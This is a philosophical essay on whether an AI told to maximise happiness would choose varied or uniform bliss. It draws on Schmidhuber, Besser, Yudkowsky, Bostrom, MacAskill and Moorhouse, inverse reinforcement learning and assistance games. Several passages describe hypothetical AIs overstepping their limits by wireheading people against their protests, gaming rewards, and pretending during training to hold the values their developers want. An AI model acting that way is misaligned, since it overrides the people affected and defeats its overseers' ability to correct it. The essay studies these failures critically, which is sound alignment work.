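If people value novelty for itself, they don't value every kind equally, since static on a television screen is always new and nobody watches it for long. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) proposed a formal account of what makes something interesting, based on data compression. Compressing data means finding a regularity that allows a shorter description. Newton's law of gravity, for example, lets us describe the paths of countless falling apples with one short formula and a few details about each apple.

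Schmidhuber calls data more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits the observer needs to describe them. He then defines how interesting they are as the rate at which this beauty increases:

*I*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) ∼ ∂*B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) / ∂*t*

Here *D* is the data, *O*(*t*) is the state of the observer at time *t*, *B* is beauty and *I* is interestingness. In other words, something is interesting while the observer is getting better at describing it. The table gives invented numbers for a listener who hears three recordings four times each.

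| Recording | Bits needed at 1st hearing | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Bits saved at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| An unfamiliar song | 1,000 | 700 | 600 | 600 | 300, 100, 0 |

Silence is boring because it leaves nothing to learn, and static is boring because it has no pattern the listener can learn. A song is interesting for a while, and the listener may still find it beautiful after the interest fades. Schmidhuber therefore advises someone choosing a song to avoid both the one they have just heard ten times and one so strange that they can't find a pattern in it. He also recalls learning to juggle as an adult and noticing an idiotic grin on his face in the mirror each time he improved.

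This account explains why new colours don't make an old game level interesting again: the player has almost nothing to learn from them. It also explains why people with some training in twelve-tone music tend to like it more than people with none, and it suggests how curiosity could have gone from a useful habit to a drive. Schmidhuber argues that when rewards are rare and computing power is limited, curiosity helps so often that designers should build it into a machine from the start, rather than leave the machine to work out that it helps. Evolution may likewise have built curiosity into our ancestors, who could not calculate the value of information as an ideal agent would.

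Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people respond to their own progress. In an online game, 382 people chose freely among four families of monsters and guessed what each monster liked to eat. In three families the tastes followed rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth they were random. The models that best predicted people's choices included both how fast people were improving and how often they guessed correctly. But participants told to learn as much as possible chose the random family 37% of the time, though it had no rule to learn. Like the participants who kept returning to the random images, they did not lose interest in noise as quickly as Schmidhuber's account would suggest.

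The account also leaves out how much the new knowledge matters. It counts only bits, so by this measure a wallpaper pattern can be as interesting as an insight into why a friendship failed.

Forgetting causes another difficulty if we measure how interesting a life is only by adding up gains in understanding. Suppose an AI erases a woman's memory of her favourite novel every night, and she reads it every morning as if for the first time. By that measure, she has one of the most interesting lives imaginable.

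*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) addresses a similar problem in artificial agents rewarded for making progress. The proposed reward subtracts losses as well as adding gains, and both are measured on a fixed set of test data that the agent can't tamper with. If *L*ₜ is the agent's error on this test after step *t*, its reward for that step is *L*ₜ₋₁ − *L*ₜ. These rewards add up to *L*₀ − *L*ₜ, the total improvement since the start, so an agent gains nothing by forgetting something and learning it again.

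By this measure, the woman's thousandth morning with the novel adds nothing to her first. The measure also limits the total interest in a life to what there is to learn, which matters if novelty can run out. But the woman might reply that she was absorbed in the book every morning, and that the sum doesn't count this.

### Is interest a kind of pleasure?

Besser, who counts interest as a value distinct from pleasure, would side with the woman. Besser thinks the value of an interesting experience lies in how it feels to the person having it. In her example, two women read the same biography of Jack Kerouac. Ingrid can't put it down, compares every episode with his novels, and plans to read all the other biographies. Anna has to force herself to finish, and remembers only that Kerouac left his daughter. Since the book is the same, whether the experience is interesting depends on what the reader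 brings to it. Besser describes what Ingrid feels and Anna doesn't as cognitive arousal, in which parts of the mind that were at rest become active.

Her best evidence that this feeling is not a pleasure comes from experiences that are both interesting and uncomfortable, such as coming across a snake in your path, or reading about Charles Manson and feeling for the young women who followed him. The discomfort is part of what makes these experiences interesting, and she doesn't think it makes them less valuable.

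Besser considers how two hedonist philosophers could reply. Ben Bramble thinks that pleasant feelings are more diverse than we realise and that we don't always notice them, so Ingrid may feel pleasure even where she reports only fascination. Chris Heathwood counts an experience as a pleasure if the person wants it for its own sake while having it, however uneasy it feels. On either view, interest would be a kind of pleasure, so its value would not count against hedonism.

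Besser answers that psychologists and economists use "pleasure" to mean feeling good, which they can measure, and that people are more likely to pursue interesting experiences if philosophers recognise them as valuable in their own right. These are good reasons to keep "pleasure" and "interesting" as separate terms, but they don't show that Bramble is wrong about what people feel. It is hard to see how anyone could show that he is wrong if the pleasure can go unnoticed.

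Heathwood's reply is safer, but it weakens the case for uniform bliss. If pleasure includes every experience a person wants for its own sake, then an absorbing and slightly frightening book is a pleasure to anyone who wants to be reading it. The most pleasant life for that person may then be varied. A hedonist who wants to recommend uniform bliss must define pleasure more narrowly, as a particular good feeling, and Besser's examples challenge that definition.

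Even if Besser is right, a machine could supply what she values. In a reply to her critics, *Engagement, Experience, and Value* (2023), she considers whether a person with Alzheimer's disease who reads the same book every day might find it as interesting as a philosopher finds a new project. She says this is possible because only the experience counts. For her, novelty is good only because it tends to make experiences interesting.

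Besser's view would rule out uniform bliss in its strict form. She describes an engaged mind as one whose thoughts lead to further thoughts, and that can't happen in an experience that never changes. But her view gives no reason to object to an AI that lets people relive the same fascinating day over and over and makes them forget it each night.

### Real discovery as well as joy

Yudkowsky would object to that. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible but said he would never take them. Stock replied that real science couldn't compete with how fun the pills would be. Yudkowsky took this as a reason for making sure he avoided them.

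He does not deny that scientists enjoy discovery, or that they partly do it for the enjoyment. He argues that an action can have several good results without any one of them being the only reason for it. Someone who takes ibuprofen to finish a piece of writing wants both to be rid of the headache and to finish the piece. To show that happiness is all we value, a hedonist would have to show that it is the only reason behind every choice, which is much harder than showing that it is usually one of the reasons.

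Yudkowsky doesn't think discovery is valuable without anyone to enjoy it, either. He concludes that he would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them. For full value, he wants both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. The pill provides only the joy. So does the repeated day after the first time, because the person discovers nothing new.

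Yudkowsky also cares whether people reach their happiness by their own efforts, even if they could never tell the difference. Someone who solves a problem that an AI has secretly arranged for them to solve may feel as proud as if they had done it without help, but Yudkowsky would value that future less.

None of this proves that Stock was wrong to want the pill. Yudkowsky reports what he values and shows that he can value it consistently, but a hedonist can still say that Yudkowsky would be better off giving up the laboratory and taking the pill. His example does clarify what is in dispute, because Besser could object to the pill only if it left the mind idle, while Yudkowsky would refuse it even if it produced the most absorbing experience possible.

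### People who are content with repetition

The economist Robin Hanson commented under *In Praise of Boredom* that the boredom it describes might be Yudkowsky's idea of boredom and not a human one. He pointed out that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way for years, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. He thinks that when they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

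Yudkowsky asked in reply whether these people eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time. Their lives look repetitive from a distance, but he doubted that they played the same level of the same game every time. This shows that their lives contain variety, but Hanson's objection was about why they want it, and someone can order a different dish every night just because they enjoy it more.

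Ten and colleagues' experiment partly supports both of them. Participants who could choose any monsters, with no instructions to learn, chose from the easiest family 33% of the time, more than from any other. Yet nearly 30% of them learned the rules of all three families that had rules.

Another reader of the essay divided people who like video games into those who can play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times and those who must have the latest *Final Fantasy*. He thought a friendly AI would waste energy by giving the first group an endless series of new games. He also wondered how it should divide resources if the second group's fun grew more complicated and required more of them.

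Some readers suspected that the *Mario Kart* players were getting novelty after all. Perhaps the players notice small differences between races that other people miss, and those who play against friends also respond to what their friends do. A similar suggestion about watching the same film repeatedly drew the objection that if even this counts as novelty, the word has lost its ordinary meaning.

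A stricter test would be to offer a player exactly the same race every time, with the same opponents making the same moves and the same jokes. Most players would probably soon give up. Yudkowsky could then say that they had wanted novelty all along, but a hedonist would say that they had just stopped enjoying the game. If a player remembered every race and was still content after the thousandth, that would be evidence that some people can do without new insight, at least in their games. An AI that kept replacing this player's game with new ones would serve other people's wish for variety and ignore what this player wants.

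## What would an AI told to maximise happiness do?

An AI whose only goal was to maximise happiness could keep finding new things for people to enjoy, or it could change people so that they never tired of the old ones, which would make them easy to keep happy. Several writers on AI risk expect it to change people or replace them with something easier to please, an argument that grew out of a proposal about smiles.

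### From smiles to endless loops

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then build this ability into far more intelligent machines and use it to reward those machines only when people were happy.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* recounts that Yudkowsky thought an AI told to maximise happiness might measure its success by the number of smiling faces. Once it had enough power, it might fill the universe with microscopic smileys, which take far fewer resources to make than happy people. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than any human does, so it would not mistake a tiny picture of a smile for a real one.

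Even if that is right about the smileys, a perfect judge of expressions would still give the highest score to a person in drugged bliss, because that person really would look and sound happy. A weak machine can make people smile only by doing things like telling good jokes or curing diseases, so its training never shows whether it would choose a drug over a joke if it could use either.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which an AI meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes into people's pleasure centres.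 It might do better still by copying their minds onto computers, giving the copies a digital drug, and playing the best minute in an endless loop.

Ordinary software already does something similar on a small scale. George Dantzig, a pioneer of mathematical optimisation, once asked a computer for a diet that would leave him feeling full, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. His formula favoured foods that weighed the most after subtracting their water, and his data wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water. Dantzig could cross out the vinegar, but an AI that carried out its own plans might act before anyone could correct them.

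The problem remains even with a more scientific definition of happiness. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses a definition from research by Berridge and others, in which pleasure is a "gloss" that the brain's hedonic hotspots add to a sensation. An AI told to maximise this gloss could add as much of it as possible to everything people feel. People could still climb mountains and read novels, and would find all of it delightful, which would be close to varied bliss. But the AI could instead apply the gloss to one experience that it could easily supply, such as lying motionless on the ground.

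The goal gives the AI no reason to prefer the mountains. If they take more resources than the patch of ground and add no extra pleasure, the AI has a reason to avoid them. If its goal covers any mind, and not just the people now alive, it need not keep humans. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each running an endless loop of the most pleasant experience possible.

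### Why repetition wins

The loop follows from a simple assumption, that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments:

*V* = *v*(*x*₁) + *v*(*x*₂) + … + *v*(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ is what happens in the first moment, *v*(*x*₁) is how good that moment is, and so on up to moment *n*. Each term depends only on its own moment, so the AI maximises the total by choosing the best option for each moment separately. If the same options are always available and one is better than all the others, the life with the highest total repeats that option *n* times.

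If only the experience counts, an AI can give people good moments that seem to need a history without that history being real. The joy of meeting an old friend normally comes from years of friendship, but the AI can supply the memory of those years along with the reunion, and then repeat both.

An example shows how boredom affects this argument. A woman has six days and can spend each one hiking (A), playing music (B) or reading (C), which are worth 10, 9 and 8 to her. If she gets bored, each repeat of an activity is worth 2 less than the time before.

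| Plan | Total without boredom | Total with boredom |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAAA | 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 60 | 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 30 |
| ABCABC | 10 + 9 + 8 + 10 + 9 + 8 = 54 | 10 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 48 |

While she can get bored, no plan scores more than 48. An AI that maximised her happiness but could not alter her brain would therefore give her a varied week, and an observer might conclude that it cared about variety. If it later learned to remove boredom, it would do so and send her hiking every day, because her felt happiness would rise from 48 to 60. On her original scale, the week of hiking would score 30, down from 48 for the varied week.

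Whether she has gained 12 or lost 18 depends on what the original scale measured. A hedonist would say it measured only how the days felt. The sixth hike used to be worth nothing because she was sick of hiking, and it is now worth 10 because she no longer is. But if she valued variety for its own sake, the scale also measured whether the week had the variety she wanted, and the operation has only stopped her from noticing that it is missing.

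The AI might not need to operate. Boredom builds up within a single mind, so the AI could get the same total of 60 by creating six people who each live for one day, go on one hike and never get bored. If six such people took no more resources to support than one woman for six days, an AI that cared only about total happiness would have no reason to prefer her.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to the whole future in "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*. On some moral views, the value of the future is the sum of the value of its separate regions of space and time. The best future then contains as many copies as possible of whichever arrangement of matter and energy produces the most value per unit of resources. If only pleasure counts, this arrangement is called "hedonium".

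MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open how large the arrangement would be. It could be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a whole planet over a long stretch of history. On that planet, everyone might lead a long and varied life, and only someone who compared it with the other planets would notice any repetition. So adding up value leads to uniform bliss only if the things added up are as short as moments. Someone who thinks value belongs to whole lives can add up lives instead and keep the variety within each one.

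### Putting variety into the goal

An obvious remedy is to make variety part of the AI's goal. In the six-day example, the programmers could tell the AI to subtract 2 from a day's score for each earlier day the woman did the same activity, whether or not she feels bored. Six hikes without boredom would then score 60 − 30 = 30 and the varied week 54 − 6 = 48, so the AI would no longer gain by removing her boredom and repeating the hike.

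The AI would still have a reason to remove the woman's ability to feel bored, though. If she can feel bored, the second hike loses 2 because she enjoys it less and another 2 because of the penalty, so the varied week scores only 42. Removing the feeling would bring the score back to 48. She would have a varied life but wouldn't mind if the variety stopped. The programmers might not have considered whether this protects her wish for variety or only the variety itself.

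A cruder rule would work less well. Suppose the AI has already removed her boredom and maximises felt happiness plus a bonus of 5 for each kind of activity in the week. Six hikes score 65, and the evenly mixed week scores 69. The best plan is four hikes and only one day each of music and reading, which scores 57 + 15 = 72.

The AI could score higher if it decided what counted as a different kind of activity. It could give her boots in a new colour each morning, count these as six kinds of hike, and score 60 + 30 = 90. This is the old problem of counting a repainted video game level as a new one. Nobody has written a complete list of the differences people care about.

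The programmers could avoid the list by using the woman's own sense of novelty as the measure. But the AI could then produce that sense directly. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined a mind that feels it is having incredibly novel experiences while nothing new is happening to it.

Muehlhauser and Helm compare such an AI to a genie that will return in fifty years, ask for a complete set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. The genie follows the principles exactly, without common sense. Each repair to the variety rule adds another principle, and an omission can't be corrected later. This is a good argument against giving a very powerful AI a short, fixed formula, but it assumes the AI will have no common sense.

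### Wouldn't a clever AI know that nobody meant this?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected to a story in which an AI declares that it is doing its utmost for human happiness, then forces everyone onto a dopamine drip while they scream in protest. If a human proposed this as a way to make everyone happy, most people would consider him insane. Loosemore asked why anyone should call a machine superintelligent for doing it. He argued that an AI able to carry out the plan would surely know that people who asked for happiness had not asked for this, and that the plan resulted from a programming error.

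He limited his objection to wireheading by force. He considered it a serious and open question whether people should be able to choose it for themselves, and he would not have called anyone insane for wanting to allow it.

Bostrom replied that the AI may understand perfectly well that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended, but she uses the loophole anyway because her job is to reduce her client's tax. Likewise, the AI can predict every scream and still treat it as a brief fall in happiness that will end when the drip starts to work.

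This answers the charge that the AI must be stupid or inconsistent. But it works only if the AI's goal is separate from its understanding, with a formula for happiness in one place and everything the AI knows about people in another. Loosemore favoured a different design, in which many weak constraints together determine what the AI does and no single one can dominate. In such a system, a high dopamine reading would be one sign of happiness among thousands, and the screaming would be strong evidence against happiness.

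Even that design could fail against a gentler AI that first persuaded people to want the drip, or altered them so that they did. Nobody would scream, so the clearest sign that something had gone wrong would be missing.

Language models have changed this exchange because they do understand such intentions. A model asked how to make a lonely grandmother happy will suggest phone calls and visits, and it can explain why an electrode is not what the user meant. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that these models learn human values along with human knowledge from what people have written. It also argues that they have no goals of their own and take them from their users' prompts. On this view, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, does not apply to them.

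The smiley objection to Hibbard's original design is now largely out of date. Engineers no longer need to define happiness by a facial expression, because they can use a system that understands the word about as well as they do. Loosemore's account of concepts as held together by countless weak constraints also fairly describes what a language model learns from text.

But a model that understands an intention may still not act on it. Developers train language models further with rewards, and a reward can encourage behaviour they didn't intend. When Africa and Ting rewarded a small model for the grades it gave its own summaries, the grades rose but the summaries stayed poor. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* itself treats such mismatches as a real problem. It also doesn't help much that a model has no goals of its own, because here someone has told the AI to maximise happiness.

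The person giving the instruction may also have no clear intention for the AI to grasp. Most people who ask an AI to make everyone as happy as possible have never thought about bliss loops, so the AI would have to work out what they would say if they had. But a convinced hedonist may have thought about bliss loops for years and want them. An AI that understood this hedonist perfectly and obeyed would produce uniform bliss.

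### Would the loss of boredom alone ruin the future?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human values have several dimensions, and that losing just one could leave the future with almost no value. His first example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.

He would welcome a future unlike the present, such as a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he couldn't follow. But if human values stop shaping the future, he expects something dull that nobody would mourn if it were lost.

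How much value the replayed experience would lose depends on what a repeat is worth. Suppose a varied future contains a million different moments worth 10 each, or 10 million in total. Another future contains one of these moments a million times, and each repeat keeps a fraction *r* of the original value. The total is then

10 + 999,999 × 10*r*.

If repeats are worth nothing, the total is 10, a millionth of the varied future's value, and Yudkowsky is right that almost all the value is lost. If each repeat keeps 30% of the original's value, most of the value is still lost, but the total is roughly 3 million, which is a great deal. For a hedonist, *r* is 1 as long as each repeat feels as good as the original, so no value is lost.

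MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a way to find out what someone really thinks about such a case. They count one future as more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the first and near-term human extinction is better than getting the second for certain. Someone who thinks repeated bliss loses most of the future's value should therefore prefer a coin toss between a varied future and extinction to guaranteed uniform bliss. Someone who thinks repeats are worth nothing should prefer even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the varied future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of endless bliss. They may still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. Many people who dislike uniform bliss would probably hesitate to choose these gambles over it.

 

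In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one must be barren. Today's world without any harm or pain might be worth only that much, and most people would be delighted to live in it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02. If diversity is the factor that scores 0.03, a future of happy and free clones would be nearly worthless.

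If the factors add up instead, the same flaw removes at most a sixth of the total. The case for multiplying rests partly on a comparison with ordinary lives. A life that goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in value to an average life than to the best ones. That would be a large loss from a single problem, but an average life is still far from worthless, so the comparison supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

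It is also uncertain whether anyone would build an AI that lacked boredom. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares the omission to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might do that, and a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom. But AI systems trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, and she expects a system trained on human values to make small errors throughout rather than omit a whole component.

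The six-day example partly supports her. Suppose the AI learns that the woman values repeats less, but underestimates how much less.

| Loss per repeat in the AI's goal | Plan the AI chooses | Value on the woman's own scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | ABCABC | 48 |
| 1 | AAABBC | 48 |
| 0.5 | AAAABB | 44 |
| 0.25 | AAAAAB | 39 |
| 0 | AAAAAA | 30 |

If the AI gets her boredom wrong by half, she loses nothing, and if the error is three quarters, she loses 4 points out of 48. She ends up hiking every day only if the AI ignores boredom almost completely. Grace allows for a worse case, in which an AI only pretends during training to have the values its developers want, and its real values could be almost anything.

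The table has only three activities, but a powerful AI could invent others. Joe Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* describes an argument known as "extremal Goodhart". Two scales can give similar scores to familiar options and very different scores to options far outside that range, which is where an AI that searches hard enough will look. The AI might devise a new kind of day that scores 1,000 on the scale it has learned and 3 on the woman's. Her past choices could not have exposed the error, because she had never been offered such a day. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two scales diverge.

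Human moral theories may diverge in the same way. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares them to train lines that share a track through a city centre and end up on opposite sides of the region. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that hedonism, preference theory and objective-list theory mostly support the same choices today, because money, health and education make people better off on all three theories of wellbeing. The theories would support very different choices in a civilisation that could design minds.

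Grace points out that people's values differ, probably even after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, letting it decide the future would be no worse on average than letting another person decide. Carlsmith finds human disagreement less reassuring. Some of his friends approve of repeating the best experience forever, or of living in an experience machine. If their values would ruin the future, then by Yudkowsky's standard these friends are as dangerous as an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips.

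Yudkowsky could answer that people who favour uniform bliss would change their minds if they thought about it for longer. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Those who favour bliss could equally expect Yudkowsky to change his mind. Even hedonists might come into conflict if each group wanted to fill the universe with its own slightly different version of perfect pleasure.

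MacAskill and Moorhouse don't take a side. If an objective-list theory is true, a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but never grow or choose anything could lose almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of friendship, art and discovery could be a terrible waste, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss. The inhabitants of either future might not complain, because the happiness machines would be content, and so would the artists, who would not know how much pleasure they were missing.

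## Would an AI that learned people's preferences avoid this?

Programmers could build an AI that works out what people value from evidence, an approach called value learning, instead of giving it a formula for happiness. Such an AI might preserve variety, since most people already put some into their lives. But if it learned from everything people did, it would also treat snacking, gambling and staying up late watching videos as evidence of what they value.

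### From what people choose to what they value

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. Instead of giving the system a reward to earn, an engineer has it observe behaviour and look for a reward that would explain it. To do this, it needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common one:

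*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*c*))

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability that a person chooses option *c*, *U*(*c*) is how much they expect to value it, and *β* is how reliably they choose what they value. If *β* is 0, they choose at random, and as it grows, they more often choose the option they expect to value most.

Suppose a man watches short videos on nine evenings out of ten and phones a friend on the tenth. He is nine times as likely to choose the videos, so with *β* = 1 the formula puts their value ln 9, or about 2.2 units, above that of the phone call. An AI that trusted this result would find him more videos. By the same reasoning, it would conclude that a daily heroin user values heroin above almost everything else, and it would treat the repeated button-pressing of Heath's patient B-19 as strong evidence for wireheading.

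A more realistic model allows for temptation. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) suggest that a reward *d* days away may feel like only 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two feel like about $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

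Evans and colleagues applied their model to a simulated character who ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. On the way to the cafe, the character took a long route that avoided a doughnut shop. Under a model that allows only for random error, the character prefers doughnuts and the long route was a fluke. Their model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the cafe, because someone who preferred it but expected to give in to temptation would have reason to take the long route. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the character preferred the cafe.

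The woman who turned the dial of her thalamic stimulator all day also sometimes begged to have her access limited. An AI that allowed for temptation could interpret the begging as an attempt to avoid it, whereas a cruder AI would only count how often she turned the dial. But 59% is not much better than chance, and a change of habit can have explanations other than temptation. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for a trip by a character who had previously favoured the cafe. They rated temptation highest, but one of the alternatives was that the character wanted variety. If an AI mistook that wish for weakness of will, it would protect people from something they wanted.

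In the six-day example, an AI could miss this wish altogether. As long as the woman can get bored, her best six days include hiking, music and reading twice each. An AI that gives each activity one fixed value will conclude that she likes all three equally and that any combination is equally good. If hikes are the cheapest to arrange, it will send her hiking every day, even when she is bored with it.

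Zhi-Xuan and colleagues link this kind of mistake to adding up a separate reward for each step. That sum can't easily express a wish about a longer period, such as keeping a promise, unless the description of each step includes the relevant history.

Collecting more data wouldn't solve all of these problems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it. The man with the videos may love them and choose sensibly, prefer his friend but be weak-willed, or hate the videos and consistently choose what he wants least. All three accounts can predict his choices on those ten evenings and on the next ten thousand. A rule that favours simpler explanations doesn't reliably exclude even the third account, which seems absurd.

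An AI therefore needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get all of them by watching people. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about people who discount the future as in the dollar example. Even with the right model of their impatience, an AI can't learn enough from their behaviour to identify the best course of action for them.

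Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people's choices give reliable information only about situations they actually face. Nobody has yet been offered permanent, perfected bliss, so an AI would have to guess people's preferences about it from their choices about much weaker pleasures.

### An AI that knows it could be wrong

An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask before it does anything drastic. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what produces it, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

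*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with training an AI on human ratings. An AI rewarded according to ratings may gain by deceiving its raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so the AI gains nothing by tricking someone into saying they are happy.

Suppose that permanent bliss is worth 100 to this woman if she would truly want it and −200 if she would not, and that leaving her alone is worth 0. The AI is 90% sure that she would want it. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. If it asks first and her answer is reliable, it goes ahead only when she wants it to, so the expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90. It should ask unless asking would itself reduce the value by more than 20.

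This protection weakens as the AI becomes more confident. At 99.9% confidence, asking raises the expected value only from 99.7 to 99.9, so even a small delay could outweigh the benefit. The AI's confidence depends on its model of human behaviour, and a crude model that counted button presses could make it very confident.

An AI that knew of De Brigard's experiment might also dismiss the woman's refusal as mere attachment to the familiar. It might be right, but a rule that lets an AI set aside every refusal it can explain gives her very little protection.

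Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that impossibility results from voting theory apply when one robot acts for people who want different things, and that people may mislead the robot to get the outcome they prefer. If an AI adds up everyone's payoffs, someone who mildly prefers variety has a reason to act as if they could not bear uniform bliss.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines the game so that the human knows the goal from the start and only the robot has to discover it. That is reasonable for someone who wants help building a house, but much less so for someone deciding between bliss and a varied life, who may have no settled view to teach. The 2016 version also treats the human's goal as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the AI changes that goal.

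### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's proposal does not require people to know what they want yet. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who decides to take box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In another sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. Under his proposal, a powerful AI would work out, or extrapolate, the volition of humanity as a whole and act on it.

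The first four conditions describe how to extrapolate. The AI should ask what people would wish if they:

- **knew more**, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes;
- **thought faster**, so that they noticed better ways to get what they were after;
- **were more the people they wished they were**, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, the AI does not count the murder as his volition;
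- **had grown up farther together**, because people form their values by living and arguing with others.

The remaining conditions govern how the AI uses the results. It should act where the predictions converge and people's wishes support one another, and leave options open where the predictions depend on decisions that humanity has not yet made. It should count only the desires that people would want it to count, and interpret the result as they would want, even if that means replacing the whole procedure.

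None of these conditions concerns pleasure or variety, so the procedure neither guarantees wireheading nor rules it out. Whether the AI has a reason to provide uniform bliss or withhold it depends on whether informed people would want it. Yudkowsky clearly hoped for a future with love, fun and mischief, but he refused to write his own hopes into the starting procedure.

Knowing more might not change the minds of many people who refuse bliss. A woman who turns down sushi because she expects to hate it may be wrong about the taste, but one who turns down bliss may already accept that it would feel better than anything she has known, so she would have no false expectation to correct. A defender of bliss can reply that someone can know a feeling is the best possible without knowing how good it is. The AI could therefore give her extrapolated self a memory of the feeling. If she then changed her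 mind, the AI would have to work out whether she had learned something or only acquired a craving, which she might not want counted among her preferences.

The same condition is also a problem for curiosity. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who cares about an abstract puzzle. Knowledge changes what people are interested in, and it can also end an interest by satisfying it. A woman halfway through a detective novel wants to find out who did it, but a version of her who knew everything would have nothing to find out.

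This objection leaves out that the AI is supposed to improve the life of the real woman, not her informed version. The informed version can still want the real one to finish the book without spoilers, just as a father who knows the ending can give the book to his daughter. Yudkowsky similarly thought that people should work out their own philosophical ideas, and that an AI would hurt them by showing them its reasoning about their volition.

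Yudkowsky also considered wishes that present people could not understand. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can grasp. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, an AI should not impose bliss because it predicts that people will want it in the distant future, but it should take a prediction that they will regret it into account.

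That would be valuable protection for ordinary life, but within days Yudkowsky worried that such cautious rules might make the starting procedure too hard to improve. He moved them to a list of features that humanity might choose later.

People who disagree about bliss may agree once they know more. Some who refused Weijers's experience machine feared that it would break down, and the AI could determine whether it would. But if one person values variety for its own sake, another values only how life feels, and both still hold those values after long reflection, the AI could not settle their disagreement.

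In such cases, Yudkowsky proposed weighing how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If people's wishes don't fit together at all, the AI should shut down safely. But he admitted that a large enough majority might override a minority, and he would not add a list of rights to prevent this because he expected to get some of them wrong. His main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. A minority who dreaded bliss would depend on the judge sharing their feelings, or at least taking them seriously.

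### Wellbeing, values and the good assistant

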